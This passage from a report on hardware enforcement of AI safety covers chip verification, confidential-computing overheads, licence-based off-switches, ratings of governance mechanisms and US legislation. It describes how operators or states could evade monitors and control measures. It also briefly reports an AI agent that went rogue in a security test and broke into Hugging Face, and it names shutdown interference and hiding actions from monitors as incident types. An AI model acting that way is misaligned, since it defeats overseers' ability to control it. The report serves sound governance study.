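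A perfect match shows only that the factory followed the layout, which may itself contain the hidden function. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines possible attacks from design through to manufacturing and concludes that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. By that standard, a few gateway chips might deserve more scrutiny than thousands of accelerators. The study also proposes neutral bodies to carry out the checks, and ways for companies to share manufacturing data without revealing their secrets.

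Flashbots, a research company that works on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is more optimistic in *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* and considers a verifiable supply chain "within reach". It cites research on many of the necessary pieces but still has to combine them into a working supply chain. It treats defence against physical attacks on the finished chip as a separate problem.

### The Clipper chip

Buyers have distrusted government-backed hardware before. In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls while giving the authorities a way to listen. The National Security Agency had designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret. At the start of each call, the chip sent the call's key in encrypted form. Two government agencies each held half of the number needed to decrypt that key. With legal authority, police could obtain both halves and decrypt the call.

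In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the checksum, the number the receiving chip used to check the field, was too short. With 16 bits, it had only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random fields until the other chip accepted one. The call would still be encrypted, but the field would be useless to the police.

The chip also sold poorly. Buyers could not examine the secret encryption method, and foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap. Free encryption software without government access was already available. Splitting the key between two agencies did little to reassure anyone who distrusted the US government, because both agencies were part of it. The government gave up on the chip within a few years.

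NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company statement from August 2025, presents Clipper as proof that built-in government access creates a weakness for hostile outsiders to exploit. The stored keys were an attractive target, but the flaw Blaze discovered let the chip's user escape the monitoring and keep the encryption. A guarantee processor could fail in the same way if an operator managed to satisfy its checks while running something else.

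### China, NVIDIA and the H20

NVIDIA brought up Clipper while defending the H20, a less powerful AI chip it had designed for sale in China under US export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned the company's executives over concerns that the chip might contain "tracking and positioning" functions. US policymakers were considering requiring such functions at the time. NVIDIA published its reply in English and Chinese. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official.

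Reber denied that NVIDIA's GPUs contain any backdoor or kill switch, and argued that they never should. Hospitals use the chips in scanners and airports use them in radar systems, so a criminal who gained control of a common kill switch could do damage far beyond AI. Reber compared a kill switch to a remote control for the parking brake that a car dealer keeps after selling the car. Reber accepted software for monitoring or remote wiping if the user knows about it and controls it.

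This argument is strong against a secret switch that one government or company controls. It is weaker against a device that only produces hashes or attestations, if its design is public and the owner can inspect its messages. NVIDIA's own GPUs already produce attestations. But publishing the design would not answer the objection to enforcement, because the owner could know how a device works and still be unable to overrule it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes security circuits that stop a chip from running without a valid licence.

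NVIDIA also had sales to protect in China, so its denial alone could not settle the matter. Chinese regulators had no practical way to check every circuit in the H20, just as American inspectors could not fully check a Chinese chip. A safety device in exported accelerators would attract the same suspicion, with better reason, because it really could transmit information about the owner or stop the machine.

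### Keeping every conversation or none

Users have their own reasons to distrust a monitoring device. The Secure Gateway Device design requires the operator to store users' conversations so that it can produce the text behind any hash. By contrast, when Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it promised that its servers would use a person's data only to answer the request and would delete it after sending the reply. Apple's administrators cannot read the data, and the servers can release only the types of technical record that Apple specified in advance.

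Attestation provides a way to check this promise. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and records each version in a public log. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks that the server's attestation matches a version in the log. The attestation shows which program the server is running, and outside researchers can examine that program for any way to keep or leak a conversation. It doesn't directly show that the server has deleted the conversation.

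A company can't both delete a conversation immediately and produce it for an auditor a year later. A gateway could still hash the encrypted traffic, but after the server had discarded its keys nobody could recover the text, and a replay would be impossible. A few compromises might preserve part of each promise:

- The server gives the user a signed statement that links the question to the reply, as in Proof-of-Guardrail, and deletes its own copy. Parents whose child received instructions for explosives could take the conversation and the statement to an investigator. A user who wanted the instructions would simply keep quiet.
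- A guard inside the TEE saves only the conversations it flags. Because of false alarms, a large service could still save about 100,000 harmless conversations a day.
- The operator encrypts the archive with a key that erases itself after, say, 30 days. Investigators could examine recent complaints, but the operator could avoid an audit by delaying it for a month.

Each compromise would also require the company to tell its users that the rules had changed, because a server that saves flagged conversations no longer deletes everything.

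Physical attacks threaten this privacy too, since a host that can read a TEE's memory can read the conversations in it. Apple therefore photographs the components of its own servers before sealing them and activating a tamper switch, while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also hides the sender's identity from the servers, so an attacker who breaks into one cannot easily pick out a particular person's requests. Intel does not promise that its TDX will withstand physical attacks, so privacy on the Google servers that the service now also uses depends partly on how well Google guards its server halls.

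A device installed for safety could later serve other purposes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that careless designs could help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities. After an update, a guard that looks for requests about nerve agents could look for plans for a protest. If the guard ran in a TEE, its attestation would show that the program had changed, but someone would still have to examine the new version and tell users what it did.

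### Testing the proposed answers

Designers usually address these worries by publishing the design, recording only hashes, dividing control of the keys, and giving the device as few functions as possible. The table compares what each measure can do.

| Worry | Open design | Hash-only records | Keys divided among parties | Narrow functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner opens the device | Helps defenders find flaws, and attackers too | No help | No help if the owner extracts the device's own key | Leaves fewer parts to protect |
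| The maker adds a hidden circuit | Gives inspectors a layout for comparison | No help | No help | Makes the chip easier to inspect |
| Someone abuses an off-switch | Reveals the switch | No help | Stops one party from using it alone | Removes the risk if the device has no switch |
| Outsiders read conversations | Reveals what the device should send | Keeps the text from the verifier, but not from the operator | Can lock the operator's archive | Limits what the device can collect |

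**Open designs** would have avoided one of Clipper's problems, because buyers could have examined the encryption method. Publishing a design also lets outside researchers find mistakes before anyone installs the device. But a factory can still build something different, so inspectors need to compare the physical device with the published design. Only the keys should be secret, because a device that relies on a secret design stops being safe once somebody takes one apart.

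Recording only hashes protects conversations from a verifier that follows the rules, but a hidden circuit in the hash processor could send the text instead. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues therefore lets each side check the other's processor and doesn't need a chip that both trust. The operator's archive would need separate protection, such as encryption with a key that neither side could use alone.

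With **multi-party keys**, requiring more signatures makes abuse harder but also makes needed updates easier to block. If an update to a flexHEG device needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then any *k* parties acting together can approve anything, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block any change. If two rival states must both sign, neither can install a backdoor alone, but either can refuse to fix a flaw that it is secretly exploiting. If four of five parties must sign, four can install a backdoor, but only two are needed to block a repair. Petrie and Aarne would allow different rules for different types of update, so an urgent security fix might need fewer signatures than a new restriction. The parties would then have to make sure that nobody could disguise a restriction as a security fix. Extra keyholders also help only if they are independent of one another, as Clipper's two agencies showed.

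**Narrow functions** are much better suited to verification than to content screening. A circuit that only hashes packets can be small enough for both sides to inspect, and it should rarely need an update. A guard model that screens conversations may contain billions of parameters whose effects nobody can fully predict by inspecting them, and it needs retraining as new jailbreaks appear. Whoever controls those updates can decide which subjects the hardware will block.

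## What would it cost, and how soon could it be built?

Hardware safeguards can delay replies, reduce the number of people the same machines can serve, add circuits that take up chip area and power, fill disks with logs, and require engineers to build and maintain them. Researchers have measured the delay and the lost throughput on real GPUs, but most figures for circuits, log storage and engineering work are estimates. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that an acceptable increase in cost would be 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation requires the safeguards, and 20% if senior decision-makers are committed to them.

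### What confidential mode costs on current GPUs

To attest a guard on a GPU server, the operator must run the server in confidential mode, which encrypts all data passing between the processor and the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a modest loss of throughput on a rented H100. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on another H100, equal to 15% and 17% of normal speed, and a 22% to 28% longer wait for the first token. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower, confidential speed. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, advise operators to reserve 15–25% spare capacity.

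*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest overheads for Hopper GPUs, at 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64 on an H200. These percentages also seem to use the confidential speed as the base, because the time between tokens rose by almost the same amount (35.2%) at the larger batch size. The table converts them on that assumption.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) test the newer Blackwell GPUs. Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, Phala and Confidential.ai, but they published their bad results along with the good ones.

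| Source | GPU and model | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1 to 64 | 39%, falling to 26% |
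| Yin and Wang | One B300, Qwen3.6-27B | 128 requests at once, about 1,000 tokens in and out | 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 to 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion), modified software | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |

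### Why the loss varies so much

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. In this mode, Yin and Wang's B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and instructions between the processor and the GPU, because each transfer needs encryption and some fixed preparation.

On a B200, starting one kernel took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, a difference of about 12. The serving program vLLM started about 185 kernels or groups of kernels for each new token, which added about 2.3 milliseconds. If a step normally takes *t* and confidential mode adds *d*, the share of throughput lost is

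*d* / (*t* + *d*).

With eight requests at once, a step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so the added 2.3 milliseconds reduced throughput by about 34% (2.3 / 6.8). If a larger batch stretched the step to 20 milliseconds and the added time stayed the same, the loss would be about 10%. Larger models and longer conversations also reduce the percentage loss, because the GPU does more arithmetic for each transfer. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), an early study, found the highest overhead on a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none on one with 70 billion.

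Software can remove much of the remaining loss. In an artificial test by Asad and Grunseid, bundling all the kernels for a step into a single submission cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Serving programs also normally copy finished tokens back to the host while the GPU starts on the next ones, but confidential mode makes the program wait for each copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate thread. Yin and Wang turned off this overlap in vLLM, which raised the speed from 3,550 tokens a second to 4,104, compared with 4,522 in normal mode.

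When several GPUs share a model, Blackwell also encrypts the traffic between them, which reduces the bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while reading the prompt, so the performance loss is greatest for short replies. On eight B200s, it was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens and 1% for replies of 2,048, give or take two percentage points. A separate guard model is likely to lose more performance than the chatbot it protects, because it is small and writes only a few tokens. A probe avoids most of this loss, since it reads values the chatbot has already calculated.

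Faster chips won't necessarily reduce the penalty. With the same software and workload, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell GPU, and 26% on the B300, which does arithmetic faster but transfers data no faster. The penalty is also large when operators keep switching models. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an H100 repeatedly loaded different models, throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode. An operator with enough memory should keep both the model and the guard loaded.

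### Chip area and power

Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's 183 gigabytes of memory. Asad and Grunseid conclude that the mode doesn't affect energy use, but this holds only for well-tuned software. In their worst case, the GPU drew 21% less power because it was often idle, but it produced 39% fewer tokens, so each token took about 29% more energy.

New monitoring circuits would need their own space and power. Petrie and Aarne's figures are about 0.5% of a GPU's capacity for the guarantee processor and 3% for encrypting NVLink traffic. Together, these come to 42 watts on a 1,200-watt GPU, or 4.2 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs. This is probably too high, because it assumes that encryption uses as much power as ordinary arithmetic, and circuits built for encryption use less.

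### How long the development would take

Petrie and Aarne expect that a determined outside group could develop a working flexHEG system for $10 million to $100 million. They estimate 2 to 10 person-years for a tamper-evident enclosure, 12 to 44 for the guarantee processor, about 24 for recording and checking each operation, and at least 14 for software that decides whether a job follows the rules. The total is roughly 50 to 90 person-years. The parts could be in use within two to four years, through new firmware or retrofitted hardware, if they fit existing machines easily. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new accelerators.

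Other estimates are similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that one version of flexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then retrofitted. IFP proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry would then turn into a product.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading accelerator designs to include built-in functions. Engineers have to specify the circuit, simulate it thoroughly and fit it around everything else on the chip. The factory then needs months to make the first samples, which engineers test before mass production begins. If a feature isn't ready in time for one design, engineers may have to add it to the next one instead.

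OpenAI reports that Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. OpenAI's own models did some of the design work. But OpenAI was still testing samples in June 2026, and the full schedule, from first concept to planned deployment, was about two years. Jalapeño also had to satisfy only its owner and its partners. A guarantee processor would need inspection by parties who distrust each other, and faster design tools would not necessarily shorten their negotiations. Jalapeño's nine-month design period makes the lower end of Petrie and Aarne's range more believable, but is little help in estimating how long it would take to build trust between those parties.

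### The chips already installed

Building a new function into future chips does not add it to chips already in use. NVIDIA's A100, for example, has no confidential mode and will never get one. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Petrie and Aarne estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Adding the design time gives a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If the makers started work in January 2027, accelerators with built-in flexHEG would replace those without it in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

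How fast this turnover happens depends mostly on how quickly total computing power grows. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that continued and every new chip had the function, the old chips' share of computing power after *n* years would be 1/2.3^*n*, or 43% after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. If growth slowed to a factor of 1.5 a year, their share would be 30% after three years.

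The old chips would also still work. A small share of the world's computing power may be too little to train a leading model, but a single old server can run an open-weight chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Enforcement hardware built into new chips would therefore restrict the largest training runs years before it could restrict harmful replies.

### A budget for 100,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator adds a guard, attestation and hash logging to Cankaya and colleagues' example site, which has 100,000 Hopper GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. The GPUs cost $3 billion at about $30,000 each, the price *Confidential LLM Inference* gives for an H100. The operator chooses the cheapest good guard, a probe backed by a classifier, and tunes its software for confidential mode.

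| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 1% more computation | Measured on Anthropic's service; assumed to apply here |
| Confidential mode | 3% less output | Measured on eight B200s; assumed to apply here |
| Attestation of 12,500 eight-GPU servers | 3 or 4 a second, at negligible cost | Assumed, with one attestation per server each hour |
| Disks for a year of replies and hashes | €26 million | Estimated by Cankaya and colleagues |
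| Gateway devices that hash the traffic | Unknown | Nobody has built one |
| 50 engineers for a year | $25 million | Assumed, at $500,000 each |
| Extra wait for the first token | About 60 ms for confidential mode | Measured on one B200 with a 120-billion-parameter model |
| | 10 ms in the gateway | Assumed in the published design |

The guard and confidential mode together reduce the site's output by 4%, which is equivalent to losing GPUs worth $120 million. The disks and engineers bring the total to about $170 million, counting a euro as roughly a dollar, or a little under 6% of the price of the GPUs. The total would be a smaller share of the cost of the whole data centre, which puts it close to the 5% that Petrie and Aarne consider acceptable under regulation.

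Poor choices would cost far more. Anthropic's first classifiers needed 23.7% more computation, and Wang and colleagues lost 17% of throughput on an H100 without special tuning. Together, these would cut the site's output by a third, equivalent to losing $1 billion of GPUs. Making every reply exactly repeatable would reduce output by another 4% to 15%, even with Detent. The disks would cost much less than this lost capacity.

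The 3% for confidential mode is probably optimistic for such a large site, because Asad and Grunseid measured it within a single server. On their system, confidential mode also prevents GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly over the network, and nobody has published how much overhead this adds for a service that spreads its work over many machines. The budget is also based on replies reaching the gateway as plain text, so it wouldn't apply to a service that encrypts them all the way to the user.

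Human review could cost more than everything in the table. The site would handle about 8.5 billion requests a day. At Anthropic's flag rate and two minutes per review, checking every flagged reply would take about 18,000 reviewers, so the operator would have to block most flagged replies automatically and review only a sample.

### What could be ready, and when

Within a year, an operator could run a probe on its existing accelerators, switch its Hopper or Blackwell servers to confidential mode and give users an attestation that covers the guard. It could also log traffic with commercial taps, although a verifier would have to trust whoever ran them. The attestation would be incomplete on servers with several GPUs. Yin and Wang point out that a customer renting part of a B300 server cannot verify the host software that controls the connections between the GPUs. Petrie and colleagues expect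 early systems to combine confidential computing with custom network cards, and to rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security.

Monitoring circuits in the accelerator or under its memory need a new generation of hardware. So does a direct encrypted connection between the GPU and the processor's TEE, which would remove much of the overhead of transferring data between them. A standard for this connection, TDISP, already exists, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system.

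Several other parts have no working prototype. The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a simulation, and Exstill has not yet manufactured its guard chip. FlexHEG's interlock and its automatic checks on workloads are still designs. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect it will take several years to develop physical security that can withstand attacks by a state, and early versions may have to do without it.

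## Which rules could the hardware enforce, and what does the law require?

Whoever installs a safety device has to decide what it should do when it detects a violation. It could send a report and leave everything running, or it could stop the machine. Mistakes do more harm as the response gets harsher, so a shutdown needs much better evidence than a report does.

### From a report to a shutdown

In Cankaya's example, a site with 100,000 GPUs generates 200 million tokens a second. At $2 per million tokens, it would earn roughly $35 million a day.

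| Response | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|
| Report the exchange | A few minutes of a reviewer's time |
| Block one reply | One user gets no answer and may try again |
| Suspend an account | A person loses the service until staff review the case; a business may lose a product it built on the model |
| Throttle the site to half speed | About $720,000 an hour, and slower replies for everyone |
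| Stop the site | About $35 million a day, plus any harm to people who depend on it |
| Disable the accelerators permanently | About $30,000 for each GPU |

Today's guards are accurate enough to report or block single replies, but not to shut down a site automatically, because a large service would get thousands of false alarms a day. A shutdown needs either a human decision or stronger evidence, such as failed attestations from many servers at once.

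Throttling gives people time to decide how to respond. In the worst case described earlier, an intruder could steal a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days by hiding it in the site's replies. If the operator cut the site's output to a tenth, the theft would take 23 days, and legitimate users would still have some service.

AI companies already use several of these responses in software. Ansari notes that Anthropic's published policy lets its staff throttle, then suspend, then end a customer's access. Hardware could make a response harder for the operator to ignore.

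### A chip that stops without a licence

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie's September 2025 paper, sets out how a chip could refuse to run. Nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a smuggled chip, which may be in an unknown building with no internet connection. Petrie's chip therefore stops by default and runs only while it has a recent licence. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each enforce this in a different part of the chip:

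1. When the chip is switched on, each block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a 128-bit random number.
2. The chip's owner sends these numbers to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. The authoriser signs each number with a private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuit. If the signature is valid, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
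5. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

An old licence can't be reused because the block has since generated a new random number. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block gets two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would sign about 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new number matches any of the old ones would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

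A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

The large number of blocks is the main defence against an owner who attacks the chip physically. Suppose an attacker can fool one block 99% of the time by disturbing the chip's power supply. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of fooling 1,000 blocks together is

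0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. But if all the blocks share a design error, one trick may open them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs. One uses no cryptography: the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to contain the 50 that the block asks for. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper might know half the secret. Petrie estimates that forging a licence would then take about 2²⁵ guesses, or a year at one guess a second.

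The authoriser's private key is a more attractive target than any chip. A thief could use it to license every chip indefinitely, and destroying every copy would stop the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve each use. Licences would last for days, so a broken connection would not immediately stop a data centre. A flaw in the blocks could still stop legitimate work. Each round of requests also sends out about 10 kilobytes, which may worry an operator that keeps its site offline.

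Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion. Stopping a state that has its own chip designers and factories is a more ambitious goal. The blocks don't check what a licensed chip outputs, and Petrie leaves open how the authoriser should decide whom to license.

### Which rules can a machine check?

A device can reliably enforce a rule if it can check compliance by comparing two values or by counting, but many safety rules can't be checked this way.

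| Rule | How hardware could check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run only approved models | Compare the hash of the weights with a list | Dangers that nobody found before approval |
| Screen every reply with a required guard | Attest the guard and the program that calls it | Harmful replies that the guard passes |
| Stay below a number of operations | Count them | Dangerous models that need fewer operations |
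| Keep the chip in a permitted country | Measure how long its signed answers take | A false answer made with a stolen key |
| Give no help with weapons | No definite test | – |

The last rule has no definite test because the harm depends on who is asking and why. Lawmakers could replace it with a rule that a machine can check, such as "every reply must pass this version of this guard", but that rule would still rely on the guard to classify replies as harmful or harmless.

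The law would also have to specify which kind of guard it requires, because companies offer very different ones. According to Ansari, Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic applies its own on its servers. Google lets customers set the threshold for four kinds of harm and keeps a few other filters fixed. OpenAI offers a free classifier, but a customer's program has to call it. If a law required only that "an output filter" be available, a developer could comply without ever using it.

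Limits on computing power are easy to check but go out of date. Ansari estimates that the training needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years, far below a limit set at today's figure. A developer can also get better answers from a small model by running it many times on each question, and a training limit doesn't count that computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* accepts more generally that proof that a model stayed within a technical limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

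### Twenty ways to control a model in use

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, also rates twenty ways to govern a model once it is in service. Six monitor the service, seven verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules. The twenty include filters that read prompts and replies, which Ansari's earlier survey of twenty hardware mechanisms did not.

Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that a major provider already uses. Examples are token counts, customer identification, output filters, rate limits and procedures for cutting off a customer. Attestation of a model service in a TEE and logs of which parts of a model each request activates could be ready in two to three years. Cryptographic proofs of a model's work and hardware certificates for each reply need perhaps five to ten years of research. Ansari considers energy accounting for individual requests speculative.

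A mechanism built on commercial technology can still be easy to cheat, so Ansari rated each one against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of resources with four roles: the model's developer, its operator, a user, and somebody who retrains it. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources, and three against one with state-level resources.

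None of the twenty mechanisms was adequate against an operator with the resources of a state, which can run its own servers and leave out the filters, logs and quotas. TEE attestation, signed records of an agent's tool use, and rate limits gave partial protection, and the other seventeen were inadequate. The case for rate limits is weak because a state that wants the model for its own use does not need customers, and Ansari's argument is that an operator still has to go through a commercial platform to reach large numbers of them.

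Output filters were rated adequate against only two of the twelve adversaries, a user and an operator with few resources. Somebody who retrains a model can remove its learned refusals, but a separate filter may keep working if that person doesn't control the platform. This supports keeping the filter outside the model. All the ratings against adversaries are one researcher's judgement. A second person re-rated the commercial readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same rating.

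### Six layers for an international agreement

Ansari would use hardware, export controls and international agreements to deal with state operators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, based partly on 18 expert interviews, proposes using six layers of evidence to check compliance with such an agreement.

| Layer | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the AI chips | Logs and attestations of each chip's work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
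| Network taps | Copies of data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use | Analysts need a separate computer cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie successfully |
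| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check it |

The layers have to confirm that the declared work followed the rules and that nobody did any undeclared work. Analog sensors help with both. If the declared jobs should draw 80 megawatts and the meter shows 100, something else is using the other 20.

A fully developed version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement, and several together would be stronger. If each of the six layers missed a violation half the time, and their errors were independent, all six would miss it only one time in 64. The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because a government that can threaten its engineers can discourage whistleblowers, coach the people inspectors will interview, and order those engineers to tamper with the sensors.

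The three layers that rely on people could be ready first, because they need little new technology. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get round the other three until researchers solve many of the remaining problems. The paper also warns against devices that both verify and enforce, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

All six layers are meant for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. They could help confirm that a widely used model had passed a safety test before release, but they would not identify individual harmful replies.

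### The Chip Security Act

The US proposal closest to becoming law, the Chip Security Act, concerns the location of chips. On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the text includes the act, and Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before a House committee on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers.

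A version of the act offered in June, the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows its purpose, though the negotiators may have changed details since. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-centre chips. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether somebody has diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. It wouldn't have to be part of the chip. The department could accept regular inspections, or statements from a trusted American company that still controls the chips.

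Another option is to measure the chip's distance from a known server. The server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can add delay, but this only makes the chip seem further away.

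The June version does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (a function that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. But it leaves the department's other powers intact, so it does not prohibit these functions either. Chips inside the United States are exempt. The act does not address prompts or replies.

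The act has support in both parties. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed the group of chip bills for the first time. Industry groups have opposed the act. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA privately told Representative Bill Foster, who supports the act, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. That statement is compatible with NVIDIA's public objections to backdoors and kill switches, since tracking a chip doesn't require the ability to stop it.

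Others think the act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections are optional and only "periodic", so a smuggler who knows the date could move the evidence beforehand. Rehman has no legal training and read a March version of the act, but the June text has the same wording on inspections. Rehman also considers the deadlines too long. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the first requirements would be due by the end of 2027. The department would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then take up to two more years to require them.

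### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutdown powers on 23 July 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that they introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. The agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

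The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would need the technical means to stop the model from answering, suspend particular users and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would also have to consider milder measures, such as throttling, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

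After a serious incident, the department could order the company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. Incidents include interference with a shutdown, a model that hides its actions from monitors, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million of damage. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

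A mistaken order could be expensive too. If the department shut down the example site with 100,000 GPUs, the company could ask it to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the department took up to five days to answer. That wait could cost the company about $170 million in lost sales. If the department didn't answer, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

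The bill does not require anyone to screen messages. Instructions for a nerve agent would probably not count as an incident until somebody used them to cause great harm. A lawyer might argue otherwise for a jailbroken model, because the bill's definition of losing control includes a model that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context" while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill also doesn't require special hardware. Ordinary software could stop a model, although attestations might help the department confirm that a company had obeyed an order.

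Lieu calls the bill "a common sense idea" and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in committee, and noted that it exempts incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which preceded the bill, began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

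### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert help with biological or chemical weapons. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law deals with message content only indirectly, through the company's own plan, and doesn't require a guard, a log of conversations or any hardware.

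Congress might limit what states can require of AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the introduced version of the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A November outline from one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, would instead keep state laws that give more protection. No revised bill had followed by the end of November.

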